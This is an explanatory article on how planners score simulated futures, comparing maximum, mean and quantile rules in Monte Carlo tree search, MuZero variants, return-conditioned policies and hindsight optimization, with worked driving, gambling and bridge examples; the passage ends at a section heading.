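# Optimistic scoring in tree search with stochastic learned models

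## What a planner does with simulated futures

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by simulating what could follow from it. A chess program tries moves on an internal board before it plays one, and a language model can draft several continuations of a half-finished proof before choosing one. To compare its options, the program must use an aggregation rule to turn its many simulated results into one score per option. The rule may take the maximum, the mean, or a quantile (the value below which a fixed share of the results fall), and these can lead to different choices when the results are noisy. A score is optimistic if it lies above the option's expected true value and pessimistic if it lies below. Rules that give more weight to good results tend to favour options that were lucky in simulation or that a faulty simulator overrates.

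Many planners arrange their simulated futures in a tree, with the present situation at the root and a branch for each thing that could happen next. From the 1950s on, game programs searched such trees by minimax, which meant looking as far ahead as they could, trying every move, and assuming best play from both sides (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, instead samples some of the futures and usually averages the results. It became the core of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and researchers now also apply it to the reasoning of language models.

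### A drive to the station

A driver has a train to catch in an hour. The motorway takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 70 when it jams, even if the driver turns off at the next exit, and the two are equally likely. The road through town takes 42 or 48 minutes depending on the traffic lights, also with even odds. The motorway therefore leaves +30 or −10 minutes to spare, an average of 10, and the town road leaves +18 or +12, an average of 15. A driver who goes by the best case takes the motorway, and one who goes by the average takes the town road. The average is not the only sensible goal. The tutorial *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Fu, 2018) mentions that a decision-maker might prefer to maximize the probability of some wanted event, or a quantile. If the driver cares only about catching the train, the town road is certain to succeed and the motorway has a 50% chance.

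The standard formal description of such problems is the Markov decision process. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a survey, define it by four ingredients:

- a set $S$ of states, each a full description of the situation (where the car is, what time it is, what the traffic is doing);
- for each state $s$, a set $A_s$ of available actions;
- a transition function $P_a(s, s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
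- a reward $R_a(s)$, the immediate payoff for reaching state $s$ by action $a$.

A transition is deterministic if one next state has probability 1 and stochastic if several are possible. Joining the motorway is stochastic, since the driver's next state may be "clear" or "jam". Rewards can come at several steps, so planners usually add them up, often with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. The true value of an action is the expectation of this sum.

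In a tree, a decision node marks a point where the planner chooses, and a chance node marks a point where the environment determines what happens next. The distinction reflects the order in which the planner receives information. In the card game Skyjo, for example, a player who draws from the deck sees the card only after choosing to draw, and then decides whether to keep it. *SkyNet*, a 2026 paper on the game, splits the turn into separate decisions because a single combined action would require the player to decide what to do with a card before seeing it. Similarly, the driver learns about the jam only once on the slip road.

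If the probabilities are known, the planner can solve the whole problem with arithmetic. In practice it can often only draw samples from a simulator, and Fu points out that it must then decide which of two uncertain options to simulate next on a limited budget. The simulator may contain the exact rules of the environment, as in chess, or it may be a learned model, which is trained from data to predict what follows an action, such as a traffic forecaster fitted to last year's journeys. A rollout is one simulated future, run from a state to an end point or to a fixed depth. When running to the end takes too much computation, the planner can stop early and use a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state.

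### Four phases, repeated

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one simulation at a time. For each action $a$ tried in state $s$, it stores a visit count $N(s,a)$ and a mean result $Q(s,a)$. Each simulation has four phases.

Selection starts at the root and walks down the part of the tree already in memory. At a decision node, the search adds a bonus to each action's mean score and takes the action with the highest total. The upper-confidence formula sets the bonus, which is larger for actions the search has rarely tried. At a chance node, the search adds no bonus and draws an outcome at random according to the probabilities. When the walk leaves the stored tree, expansion adds a node for the new state. Evaluation then scores that node, in the classic version by running one random rollout to the end of the game. For AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of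 Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, score a leaf as $(1-\lambda)v + \lambda z$, where $v$ is the estimate of a value function, $z$ is the outcome of a rollout, and $\lambda$ is the weight between them.

Backup then carries the score up the path to the root. If the path collected rewards $r_1, \dots, r_l$ and ended in a leaf with score $v$, the first action on it receives

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v,$$

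and the stored mean moves to

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + G}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1.$$

The planner treats actions further down the path the same way, counting only the rewards that came after each one. The four simulations of the drive below use no discount, and the only reward is the number of minutes to spare.

| Simulation | Action selected | Outcome drawn | Score | Motorway: mean (visits) | Town road: mean (visits) |
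|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | motorway | clear | +30 | 30 (1) | none (0) |
| 2 | town road | red lights | +12 | 30 (1) | 12 (1) |
| 3 | motorway | jam | −10 | 10 (2) | 12 (1) |
| 4 | town road | green lights | +18 | 10 (2) | 15 (2) |

The search tries each action once. In the third simulation it returns to the motorway, which leads by 30 to 12, and runs into the jam. The town road now has both the higher mean and fewer visits, so the fourth simulation goes there. After four draws the means equal the true averages, but only because the example uses convenient numbers. Świechowski and colleagues call the method an "anytime" algorithm because the user can stop it at any point and take the action with the best average so far. In this example, stopping after two simulations would mean taking the motorway.

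### Planning without the rules

Road traffic, unlike Go, has no rules that a programmer can write down. MuZero, a DeepMind program, showed how to run the same search with a learned model in place of the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of the game during the search to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces all three uses with one neural network made of three functions. A representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$. A prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns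 a policy (a probability for each action) and a value. The search expands a node by calling $g$ and scores it with $f$, without access to the game.

The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies accurately, so its hidden states need not resemble a board. Below the root, the search can also make illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decodes the hidden states in a search tree for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, into pictures of the board. The pictures are sharp for legal positions but blurred when the search has placed a stone on an occupied point, which suggests that the search has reached states unlike those the model was trained on.

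MuZero's dynamics function is also deterministic, with exactly one next state per action. That suits Go but not dice or traffic. Suppose that in the training data, drivers speed up after joining the motorway only when the road is clear. A model that receives only the sequence of actions will then predict an excellent result for "join, then speed up", because speeding up was a sign of a clear road in the data. The planner picks that sequence even though speeding up does not clear the traffic. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this as confounding. The unseen state between the two actions influences both the second action and the result, and values that leave it out can be biased in a stochastic world.

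*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which restores chance nodes to the search tree by splitting each transition into two steps. First, the action leads deterministically to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. Then a chance outcome, drawn from a learned probability distribution, leads to the next state. The search can choose actions but can only sample outcomes, so a good roll gets no more weight than its predicted probability.

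### A language model's answer as a path through a tree

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and this process can be described in the same terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the state as the prompt $x$ plus everything written so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the action as the next token, from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000. The policy is the model's own probabilities for the next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end, when a judge scores the finished text.

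A search tree that branches at every token is enormous, so searches over reasoning tend to use bigger steps. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) treats each sentence or paragraph as one action. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some methods in which every node is a complete answer and each branch is a rewrite of it. In searches over reasoning, a rollout means letting the model continue a partial answer until it reaches a conclusion.

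A planner can rarely check the true reward while it runs, such as whether a proof is valid or advice is good, so it uses a learned scorer instead. A reward model scores complete answers, and a process reward model scores the steps of a partial solution. For some tasks, such as coding, the planner can run the code against tests, which is better than using a learned scorer.

What the setting lacks is a chance node. The next state is the old text with the new piece appended, $s_{t+1} = [s_t, a_t]$, and the same action always gives the same result. All the randomness sits in which continuations the model happens to sample, and in the scorer. This changes what a good result is worth. The driver who simulates a clear motorway cannot order one for the real trip, but a program that samples a good answer can hand over that very text. If the scorer were perfect, taking the best of many samples would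 be entirely sound. (Chance does come back once a language model acts on something outside its own text, such as a website or a customer, because the reply is then not up to the model.)

### Luck, sampling noise and model error

A simulated score can mislead for three reasons, and more computing helps with only one of them. Write $\mu$ for the true expected result of an action, $\mu_M$ for its expected result under the planner's model, and $\bar{x}_n$ for the average of $n$ independent rollouts. Then

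$$\bar{x}_n - \mu = (\mu_M - \mu) + (\bar{x}_n - \mu_M).$$

The term $(\mu_M - \mu)$ is model error, and $(\bar{x}_n - \mu_M)$ is sampling noise. Luck, which has no separate term, is the spread of the individual outcomes, a real feature of the world that the planner cannot control.

Whether the motorway is clear depends on chance, so about half the rollouts will show a jam however many the driver runs. Extra rollouts only make the estimate of the odds more precise. Taking the mean weights each outcome by how often it occurs. Taking the maximum scores the motorway at +30 if even one rollout shows it clear, regardless of the odds. More rollouts then do harm, because they make at least one clear result nearly certain.

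Sampling noise is the error from drawing too few rollouts. The motorway's results have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 20$ minutes, and the typical error of an average over $n$ rollouts is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$: 10 minutes with four rollouts and 2 with a hundred. With four, there is a 5 in 16 chance that at least three show a clear motorway, which raises its average to 20 or more, above the town road's true value of 15. With a hundred, the chance of an average above 15 is under one per cent.

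Suppose the traffic model learned from journeys made before some roadworks began, and predicts a jam one time in five instead of one in two. Because of this model error, the motorway's average settles at $0.8 \times 30 - 0.2 \times 10 = 22$, however many rollouts are run. Silver and colleagues note that the values in a Monte Carlo tree search converge to the optimal ones as simulations accumulate, but their search used the exact rules of Go. With a wrong model, a search can at best converge to the values that are optimal under that model. Errors may also compound with depth, as Schrittwieser and colleagues warn, because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state. The spread of the rollouts gives an auditor a fair idea of the sampling noise, but only a comparison with real journeys would show that 22 is too high.

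In text search, sampling more continuations reduces the noise in an estimate but doesn't correct errors in the scorer, just as simulating more futures doesn't correct errors in a learned model. Eighty continuations of a half-finished proof give a better estimate than eight of how often the language model can complete it. But a reward model that gives extra marks for a confident tone will overrate confident answers, however many the program samples.

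### Where the rule acts

Such a system can apply an aggregation rule in four places. One is across the rollouts of a single action, where the rule combines results such as +30, −10, −10 and +30 into that action's score. Another is across competing actions, where the rule is nearly always the maximum, because the planner is meant to act on the best option it finds. When the scores are noisy, taking the maximum leads to the optimizer's curse: the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate.

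A planner also uses a backup rule, which combines the values of lower nodes into a value for the node above. Plaat compares minimax backup, used in classical chess programs, with the averaging used in Monte Carlo tree search. For language models, the rule varies with the task. Wei and colleagues list averages or sums for mathematics, the maximum for code that tests can check, and the minimum for answers built on retrieved documents, where an answer is only as good as its weakest part.

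The last place a maximum appears is best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs no tree. A program samples $n$ complete answers and returns the one a scorer rates highest.

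## Scoring one action: maximum, mean or quantile of its rollouts

After running $k$ rollouts of one action, a planner holds $k$ results, $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and needs a single score. It can take

- the maximum, $\max_i x_i$;
- the mean, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i x_i$;
- a quantile at some level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, which is the result in place $\lceil \tau k \rceil$ (that is, $\tau k$ rounded up) when the planner sorts the results from lowest to highest.

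With one rollout, the maximum, mean and quantile are equal, but they diverge from each other as the number of rollouts $k$ grows. The mean converges to the expected outcome, and the quantile converges to the value below which a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes fall. The maximum never decreases as rollouts are added, and it approaches the best outcome the simulator can produce, however rare that outcome is. If the simulator is a learned model, all three scores describe the model's distribution of outcomes, which may differ from the real one.

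### Two actions, four outcomes

A one-step problem with two actions, from *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022), shows how much the choice of score matters. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. Action 2 gives 6 or 4 with equal chance, so its true value is 5. Action 2 is better both on average and in the worst case.

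The planner runs $k$ rollouts of each action. Under the maximum, it chooses action 1 if any of that action's rollouts returns 10, since action 2 can never score above 6. This happens with probability $1 - (1/2)^k$. Under the mean, it chooses action 1 only if nearly all of that action's rollouts return 10. The table gives both probabilities and the average true value of the chosen action, with ties broken by a coin flip.

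| Rollouts per action | Maximum: picks action 1 | Maximum: true value of the choice | Mean: picks action 1 | Mean: true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.3 | 19% | 4.1 |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 0.0 | 2% | 4.9 |

With four rollouts, the mean makes mistakes because of sampling noise, and more rollouts remove them. The maximum gets worse with more rollouts. Its expected score for action 1 after $k$ rollouts is $10 - 20 \cdot (1/2)^k$, which equals the correct value of 0 at $k=1$ but rises to 8.75 at $k=4$. At $k=4$ it overrates action 2 by only 0.875, because that action's outcomes are a tenth as far apart. In effect, the maximum adds a bonus for spread that grows with the number of rollouts.

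(If the planner could keep the best rollout and hand it over, as a program can with a text whose quality it can check, the maximum would be the right rule.)

### Quantiles and attitudes to risk

A quantile lets the designer choose how much good or bad luck to assume. In the example, with enough rollouts, any quantile level above one half scores action 1 at 10 and action 2 at 6, so the search chooses action 1. Any level below one half scores them at −10 and 4, so the search chooses action 2.

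With such simple outcomes a high quantile looks just like the maximum, but the two differ when the good outcome is rare. Take a lottery ticket that pays 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise loses 2. The 90% quantile stays at −2, while the maximum jumps to 100 once a rollout wins, which has a 63% chance of happening in 100 rollouts. With fewer than ten rollouts, the 90% quantile rounds up to the top result, so a planner that nominally uses a quantile is using the maximum.

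Preferring a high quantile can be rational. Someone who needs at least 8 points to qualify for the next round should take action 1, because action 2 can never score that many. An ambulance service that has promised to reach nine out of ten calls within a fixed time has a reason to compare routes by the 90% quantile of travel time. These preferences are about real chance and would be the same if the simulator were perfect.

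Low quantiles have a blind spot, though. Consider an action that pays 8 in 99 cases out of a hundred and loses 1,000 in the remaining one. Its mean is about −2, yet its 5% quantile is 8, so a planner using that quantile would prefer it to action 2. The quantile records where the worst 5% begins and ignores how bad it gets. (Conditional value at risk, which averages the outcomes in that tail, does count the size of the loss.)

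Exponential utility is a smoother way to express an attitude to risk, and it uses the whole distribution. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, score a plan with total reward $R$ by

$$U_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda R}\right], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the score becomes the ordinary mean. A larger $\lambda$ gives good outcomes more weight, and in the limit only the best outcome counts. At $\lambda = 0.1$, action 1 scores 4.3 and action 2 scores 5.0. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the scores are 6.6 and 5.1. The preference flips at about 0.12, so even a seemingly modest $\lambda$ can make a planner choose the riskier action. The right value also depends on the units of the reward, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten.

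None of these settings corrects model error. Suppose the planner's learned model has seen only good outcomes for action 1 and predicts 10 every time. Then every quantile of its rollouts is 10, so choosing a low one changes nothing. Even with a perfect model, a low quantile can still lower action 1's score to −10. Villaflor and colleagues draw a similar distinction between work on risk-sensitive planning, which optimizes some profile of the distribution of returns, and work on conservatism, which usually discourages an agent from entering situations outside its training data, where its models may fail. A builder may want both, but taking a quantile over a single model's rollouts only sets how much risk the planner accepts.

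### A car behind a car that may brake

Villaflor and colleagues also tested the choice of rule in a simple driving simulation. The planner's car follows another car along a straight road for up to ten seconds. In half the trials, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment and stops just short of the 70-metre mark before continuing. In the other half, it immediately speeds up to the maximum of 10 metres per second. The planner cannot predict which will happen. It earns reward for distance covered and loses 100 points if it crashes.

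Their planner, the SPLT Transformer, learned from about 100,000 recorded steps of driving, some cautious and some aggressive enough to end in a collision. It consists of two separately trained networks, one for how its own car might behave and one for how the world might respond. Each network takes a short code as input, and different codes produce different behaviour: tailgating or keeping a distance for its own car, braking or speeding up for the leader. In this experiment there were eight codes for the car and four for the world, so the planner could simulate all 32 combinations. Writing $R_{ij}$ for the predicted return of behaviour $i$ when the world follows code $j$, the planner selects

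$$\max_i \min_j R_{ij},$$

which is the behaviour with the best worst case. It then carries out the first action and plans again at the next step.

Replacing the minimum with a maximum, $\max_i \max_j R_{ij}$, and changing nothing else lowered the average return from 78.5 to 46.6 and the success rate from 100% to 69%. The leading car brakes in only half of the trials, so the optimistic planner probably crashed in about six out of ten trials with braking. It also did worse than a network that imitated the recorded drivers, which scored 58.0. The cautious planner came within 0.1 points of the best controller used to collect the data.

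This is clean evidence against the maximum, because the two planners share the same learned networks. It is weaker evidence on whether the worst case is better than the mean, because nobody ran a version that averaged over the world's codes. In this task an average would probably have been cautious too. The penalty for a crash is as large as the reward for the longest possible drive (ten seconds at top speed is 100 metres), so a 50% chance of a crash would give tailgating a poor average score.

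### Beam search with the world's moves in the beam

A planner can take the maximum over chance outcomes without anyone intending it to. Trajectory Transformer, an earlier system that Villaflor and colleagues examined, is built like a language model. It treats a drive as one sequence of states, actions and rewards and predicts it piece by piece. To plan, it uses beam search, a method from text generation that keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each, and discards all but the most promising.

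A program generating text chooses every token, but a program planning a drive chooses only the actions, and the environment determines the states between them. Beam search treats actions and states alike and ranks the joint sequences by estimated return. In the two-action example, it keeps "action 1, then the good state", which has a return of 10, and drops "action 1, then the bad state". It then recommends action 1, even if the model has predicted the probability of every transition correctly.

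Filtering out improbable sequences, as Trajectory Transformer does by default, helps somewhat. In the driving task, the default settings produced no crashes but a return of only 58.8, about the same as imitation. With less filtering, the return rose to 67.3, but the car crashed in some trials because the search picked sequences in which both cars continued at top speed. The filter removes lucky outcomes only when they are rare, so it does not remove one that happens half of the time, such as the leader speeding up.

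Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that even weighting outcomes by their exact probabilities doesn't solve the problem. One popular approach treats planning as a search for the single most plausible rewarding trajectory. It maximizes $P(x \mid a)\, e^{\lambda R(x,a)}$ over the actions $a$ and the resulting states $x$ together. Every outcome in the two-action example has probability one half, so the probabilities cancel and action 1 wins for every $\lambda$, including values close to 0, where the goal is the plain average and action 2 should win. The approach does find the correct optimum when the dynamics are deterministic. On 5,000 small artificial problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that exact joint maximization did better than their own approximate planner when there was little randomness and worse when there was a lot.

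### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned policies skip the search altogether and have the same fault. The best-known example, Decision Transformer, learns from recorded trajectories, each labelled with the total reward it went on to collect. The network learns to predict which action came next, given the state and that total. To use it, an operator enters a high target return, and the network outputs the action that tended to accompany such a return in the data. By Bayes' rule, its choice follows

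$$P(a \mid R) \propto P(a)\, P(R \mid a),$$

where $P(a)$ is how often the recorded agents took the action and $P(R \mid a)$ is how often the action led to exactly that return. What the action pays the rest of the time does not enter the formula. If the operator asks for 10 in the two-action example, only action 1 has ever delivered it, so the network picks action 1 with certainty.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that the problem persists with unlimited data. In their gambling task one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. The data come from an agent that chose among the three at random. Of the recorded episodes that ended with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used a gamble whose average result is −2.5. A policy that imitates those episodes therefore earns

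$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average when the operator asks it for 1. The safe action would deliver 1 every time. The losing episodes that would have exposed the gamble carry a different label, so the policy never consults them when the target is 1.

A larger experiment used a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile appears at random after each move. Increasing the data from 5% of the set to all 5 million steps did not improve the return-conditioned policy. Paster and colleagues note that many benchmarks would have hidden this fault, because the standard robot-control tasks and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, and repeating the actions that once led to a high score will lead to it again.

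Their paper also states exactly when asking for an outcome works. Assume unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly. A policy can then reliably achieve a goal $z$ if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the probabilities come from the recorded data. In words, learning that an episode reached the goal must tell you nothing new about how the world's random events turned out. "Took the safe action" passes this test. "Won 10 points" fails it, since anyone who hears that a gambler won knows how the dice fell.

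One remedy, ESPER, averages returns across similar trajectories before conditioning the policy on them. It sorts the recorded trajectories into groups, trained so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help predict the world's next random event. Each trajectory is then labeled with its group's average return. In the gambling task, ideal groups would collect the episodes that used the same action, so a lucky gamble would be labeled −2.5 instead of 1. ESPER reached the maximum of 1.0 in this task, while the best return-conditioned policy got −0.02. In 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile, ESPER scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the return-conditioned policy. It also scored 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, but the size of the gain there is unclear because the ordinary return-conditioned policy's score is 0.8 in the paper's table and at most 0.2 in its text.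 ESPER needs a reasonably good learned model of the world, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

In the driving task, Villaflor and colleagues trained Decision Transformer and got three policies that drove quite differently by changing only the target return. The table compares them with the planners already described.

| Method in the driving task | Average return | Success rate |
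|---|---|---|
| SPLT, worst case over the world's codes | 78.5 | 100% |
| SPLT, maximum over the world's codes | 46.6 | 69% |
| Beam search, default filtering | 58.8 | 100% |
| Beam search, less filtering | 67.3 | 92% |
| Decision Transformer, target: highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, target: average return of the best recorded controller | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
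| Imitation of the recorded drivers | 58.0 | 100% |

When its target was the highest recorded return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. The researchers hand-tuned the target to 0.86 times that maximum, a value they could find only by trying a dozen in the simulator. They call it arbitrary and doubt that anyone could guess it in advance for a complicated task.

The differences were smaller in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. In a town that none of the systems had seen during training, SPLT completed 96.3% of its routes, imitation 95.3% and beam search 89.0%. The gap between SPLT and imitation is well within the variation between training runs. Implicit Q-learning, which learns a value function and does no planning, did best with 99.0%. Optimism again hurt beam search, but imitation and implicit Q-learning avoided the problem without SPLT's worst-case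 planning.

### Giving chance its own nodes

All of these faults come from treating an outcome as if the planner could choose it. A search tree can prevent this by separating decision nodes from chance nodes and applying a different rule at each. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li et al., 2021) tested how much this separation matters, using chess.

Chess is deterministic, but an opponent's replies look random to a player who can't predict them. The researchers trained one version of MuZero with the usual tree, which alternates between the player's moves and the opponent's. A "single-player" version saw only one side's moves and treated the opponent as part of the environment. Both learned from the same kind of data, about 3.5 million recorded games between people. Against the chess program Stockfish, the single-player version was far weaker, and it played worse when given more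 simulations per move.

Ozair and colleagues attribute this to a model that fails to account for the opponent's unseen moves. The likely mechanism is confounding, as with drivers who speed up only when the road is clear. In recorded games, a player captures a queen when the opponent has left it undefended. A model given only one side's moves therefore learns that capturing the queen goes well. A longer search finds more such sequences, each relying on blunders that a strong opponent will not make.

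Their alternative adds a chance node after each of the player's actions. A network compresses whatever the environment did into one of a limited number of codes, and a second network learns to predict how likely each code is. At a chance node $s$, the search follows the code $c$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{Q}(s,c) + P(c \mid s)\,U(s,c),$$

where $P(c \mid s)$ is the predicted probability of the code and $U$ is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits the code more often. The builder's assumption about the world goes into $\hat{Q}$. Setting it to the player's own estimated value $Q$ treats the environment as cooperative, and setting it to $-Q$ treats it as adversarial. With $\hat{Q} = 0$ the environment is neutral, and the search visits the codes roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so averaging the results approximates the expected value.

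Applied to the two-action example, and with enough simulations, the three assumptions come down to three familiar rules.

| Assumption at the chance node | Equivalent rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | maximum | 10 | 6 | action 1 |
| Neutral | mean | 0 | 5 | action 2 |
| Adversarial | minimum | −10 | 4 | action 2 |

In chess, the adversarial setting restored the single-player system to the strength of ordinary two-player MuZero. The neutral setting did not, and more simulations did not seem to help it. Ozair and colleagues explain that the learned probabilities reflect human players of widely varying strength, while the opponent was Stockfish. The neutral search therefore averaged correctly over the wrong distribution, a model error that the adversarial assumption happened to compensate for because Stockfish was trying to win. With dice or weather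 there is no such opponent, and assuming one would make the planner give up good gambles.

Stochastic MuZero, from a partly overlapping group of researchers, uses the neutral treatment throughout. It gives each afterstate (the position after an action but before chance has acted) a value of its own. If outcome $c$ brings reward $r_c$ and leads to state $s_c$, the value of afterstate $as$ is

$$Q(as) = \sum_c \Pr(c \mid as)\,\bigl[r_c + \gamma V(s_c)\bigr],$$

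where $V$ is the value of a state. For action 1 that gives $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0$, which is its true value.

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes two additional learned functions that make this possible. One computes the afterstate from the current state and the action. The other predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each chance outcome. During training, an encoder network receives what happened next as input and assigns it a code from a fixed list. The prediction function learns to forecast that code from the afterstate alone, so it uses only what a player knows at that moment.

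The model in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* appears to learn how much chance each game involves without being given this information. Its learned distributions collapse to a single outcome in Go and cover 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. The method beat the strong backgammon program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting while searching far fewer positions. In 2048, it averaged about 510,000 points and clearly outperformed ordinary MuZero.

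*LightZero* (2023), an independent benchmark that runs many tree-search agents under common conditions, found that the method had only a marginal advantage over MuZero in 2048 and began to struggle in versions of the game with more randomness. Chance nodes remove the built-in preference for lucky outcomes, but the planner still has to learn the probabilities, which gets harder as the number of possible outcomes grows.

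### Why planning in hindsight is still optimistic

Hindsight optimization, also called determinization, is a simpler alternative to learning those probabilities and building a tree around them. The planner samples a complete future in advance, with every dice roll, card or traffic light already fixed, so an ordinary deterministic planner can find the best plan for it. The planner repeats this for many sampled futures and averages the results. The average can still be too optimistic because each number in it is already a maximum, the value of the best plan for a known future.

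Let $R(a, \omega)$ be the return of plan $a$ in future $\omega$. Whatever the future, the best plan for it does at least as well as any particular plan $a'$, so $\max_a R(a,\omega) \ge R(a',\omega)$. Averaging both sides over the futures, and then choosing the best $a'$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\max_a R(a,\omega)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[R(a,\omega)\right].$$

The mean of the maxima is at least the maximum of the means. In the two-action example, with independent outcomes, there are four equally likely futures. In two of them, action 1 returns 10 and is the better choice. In the other two, it returns −10, so the planner would take action 2, which returns 6 or 4. The average of 10, 10, 6 and 4 is 7.5, but no real policy can average more than 5. The difference of 2.5 is the value of seeing the future before choosing.

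Fixing the first action and averaging its results over all the sampled futures avoids this mistake. Action 1 then correctly scores 0 and action 2 scores 5, because neither is followed by another decision. But an action that is followed by a later choice can still score too high. Suppose a third action leads to a game in which someone tosses a coin and hides it, and the player then calls heads or tails, winning 10 for a correct call and losing 10 for a wrong one. The true value of this action is 0. In each sampled future, though, the coin has already landed and the deterministic planner has access to the result, so it always calls correctly. The third action therefore scores 10 and beats action 2, and taking more samples does not lower its score.

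Bridge programs have this problem in practice. They typically sample possible deals of the hidden cards, solve each deal as if all four hands were visible, and add up the results. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives an example in which the player and partner hold the ace, king and jack of spades but not the queen. Taking all four spade tricks depends on guessing which opponent has the queen. Each sampled deal shows where the queen is, so the program expects four tricks every time, but the real chance of taking them is 50%. Even in the bidding, this error can lead the program to overrate contracts that need all four tricks.

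Researchers call this strategy fusion, because the program merges strategies for different deals into one that no player could follow. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) formally states the condition that solving each sampled deal separately violates. If a player cannot distinguish two histories $h$ and $h'$, a legitimate strategy $\pi$ must be the same in both, $\pi(\cdot \mid h) = \pi(\cdot \mid h')$.

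The same paper has an example of the opposite error. A first player can leave a game for a payoff of −0.6, or stay and play a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player must respond to a hidden choice. With correct play, staying is worth 0. A program that solves the game separately for each hidden choice lets the second player find the winning response every time, so it scores staying at −1 and leaves. Hindsight raises the estimated score of the player who has it, so giving it to an opponent makes the planner's own score too low.

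To fix this, the program must commit to one choice across all the futures that look alike. Cazenave and Ventos do this by storing a list of results for each line of play, with one entry per sampled deal (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). In the coin game, with one future for each side, calling heads gives $[1\;0]$ and calling tails gives $[0\;1]$. Each list averages one half. Solving the futures separately would take the better entry in each position and produce $[1\;1]$, which neither call can achieve.

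*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank et al., 1998) compared two approaches on a large collection of bridge problems. Sampling deals and solving them separately got 66% right, while a method designed for hidden information got over 95% and exposed five mistakes in the textbook that supplied the answers. Yet Cazenave and Ventos report that the best bridge programs in 2019 still solved sampled deals separately. This approach is fast, and its optimism does no harm when it inflates the scores of all candidate moves by about the same amount.

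An optimistic score can be useful when a planner treats it as an upper bound. *DESPOT* (2016), a planner for problems with partly hidden state, uses hindsight optimization to compute an upper bound on the value any policy could achieve. If the upper bound for one action is below a value that another action is sure to reach, the planner can drop the first action without examining it further.

There is a matching floor. Suppose the planner commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start and never reacts to what happens. For a sequence $a$ and a policy $\pi$ that may react to events,

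$$\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a} R\right].$$

In the coin game, if the coin stays hidden until the player calls it, the fixed plan's value and the true value are both 0, and the hindsight value of 10 is too high. If the player may look at the coin before calling, the true value rises to 10, which matches the hindsight value, and the fixed plan's value of 0 is too low. Which bound is closer to the true value depends on how much the planner will learn before it has to act.

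Relying on the floor can also reduce the reward a planner earns. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a problem in which an agent could give up reward to make its surroundings more predictable, so that it needed to react less. Their planner, which took its ability to react into account, gave up nothing and earned the full reward of 1. A planner that scored fixed sequences gave up reward for predictability it did not need and earned 0.33.

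## Comparing actions: why the top score is too high

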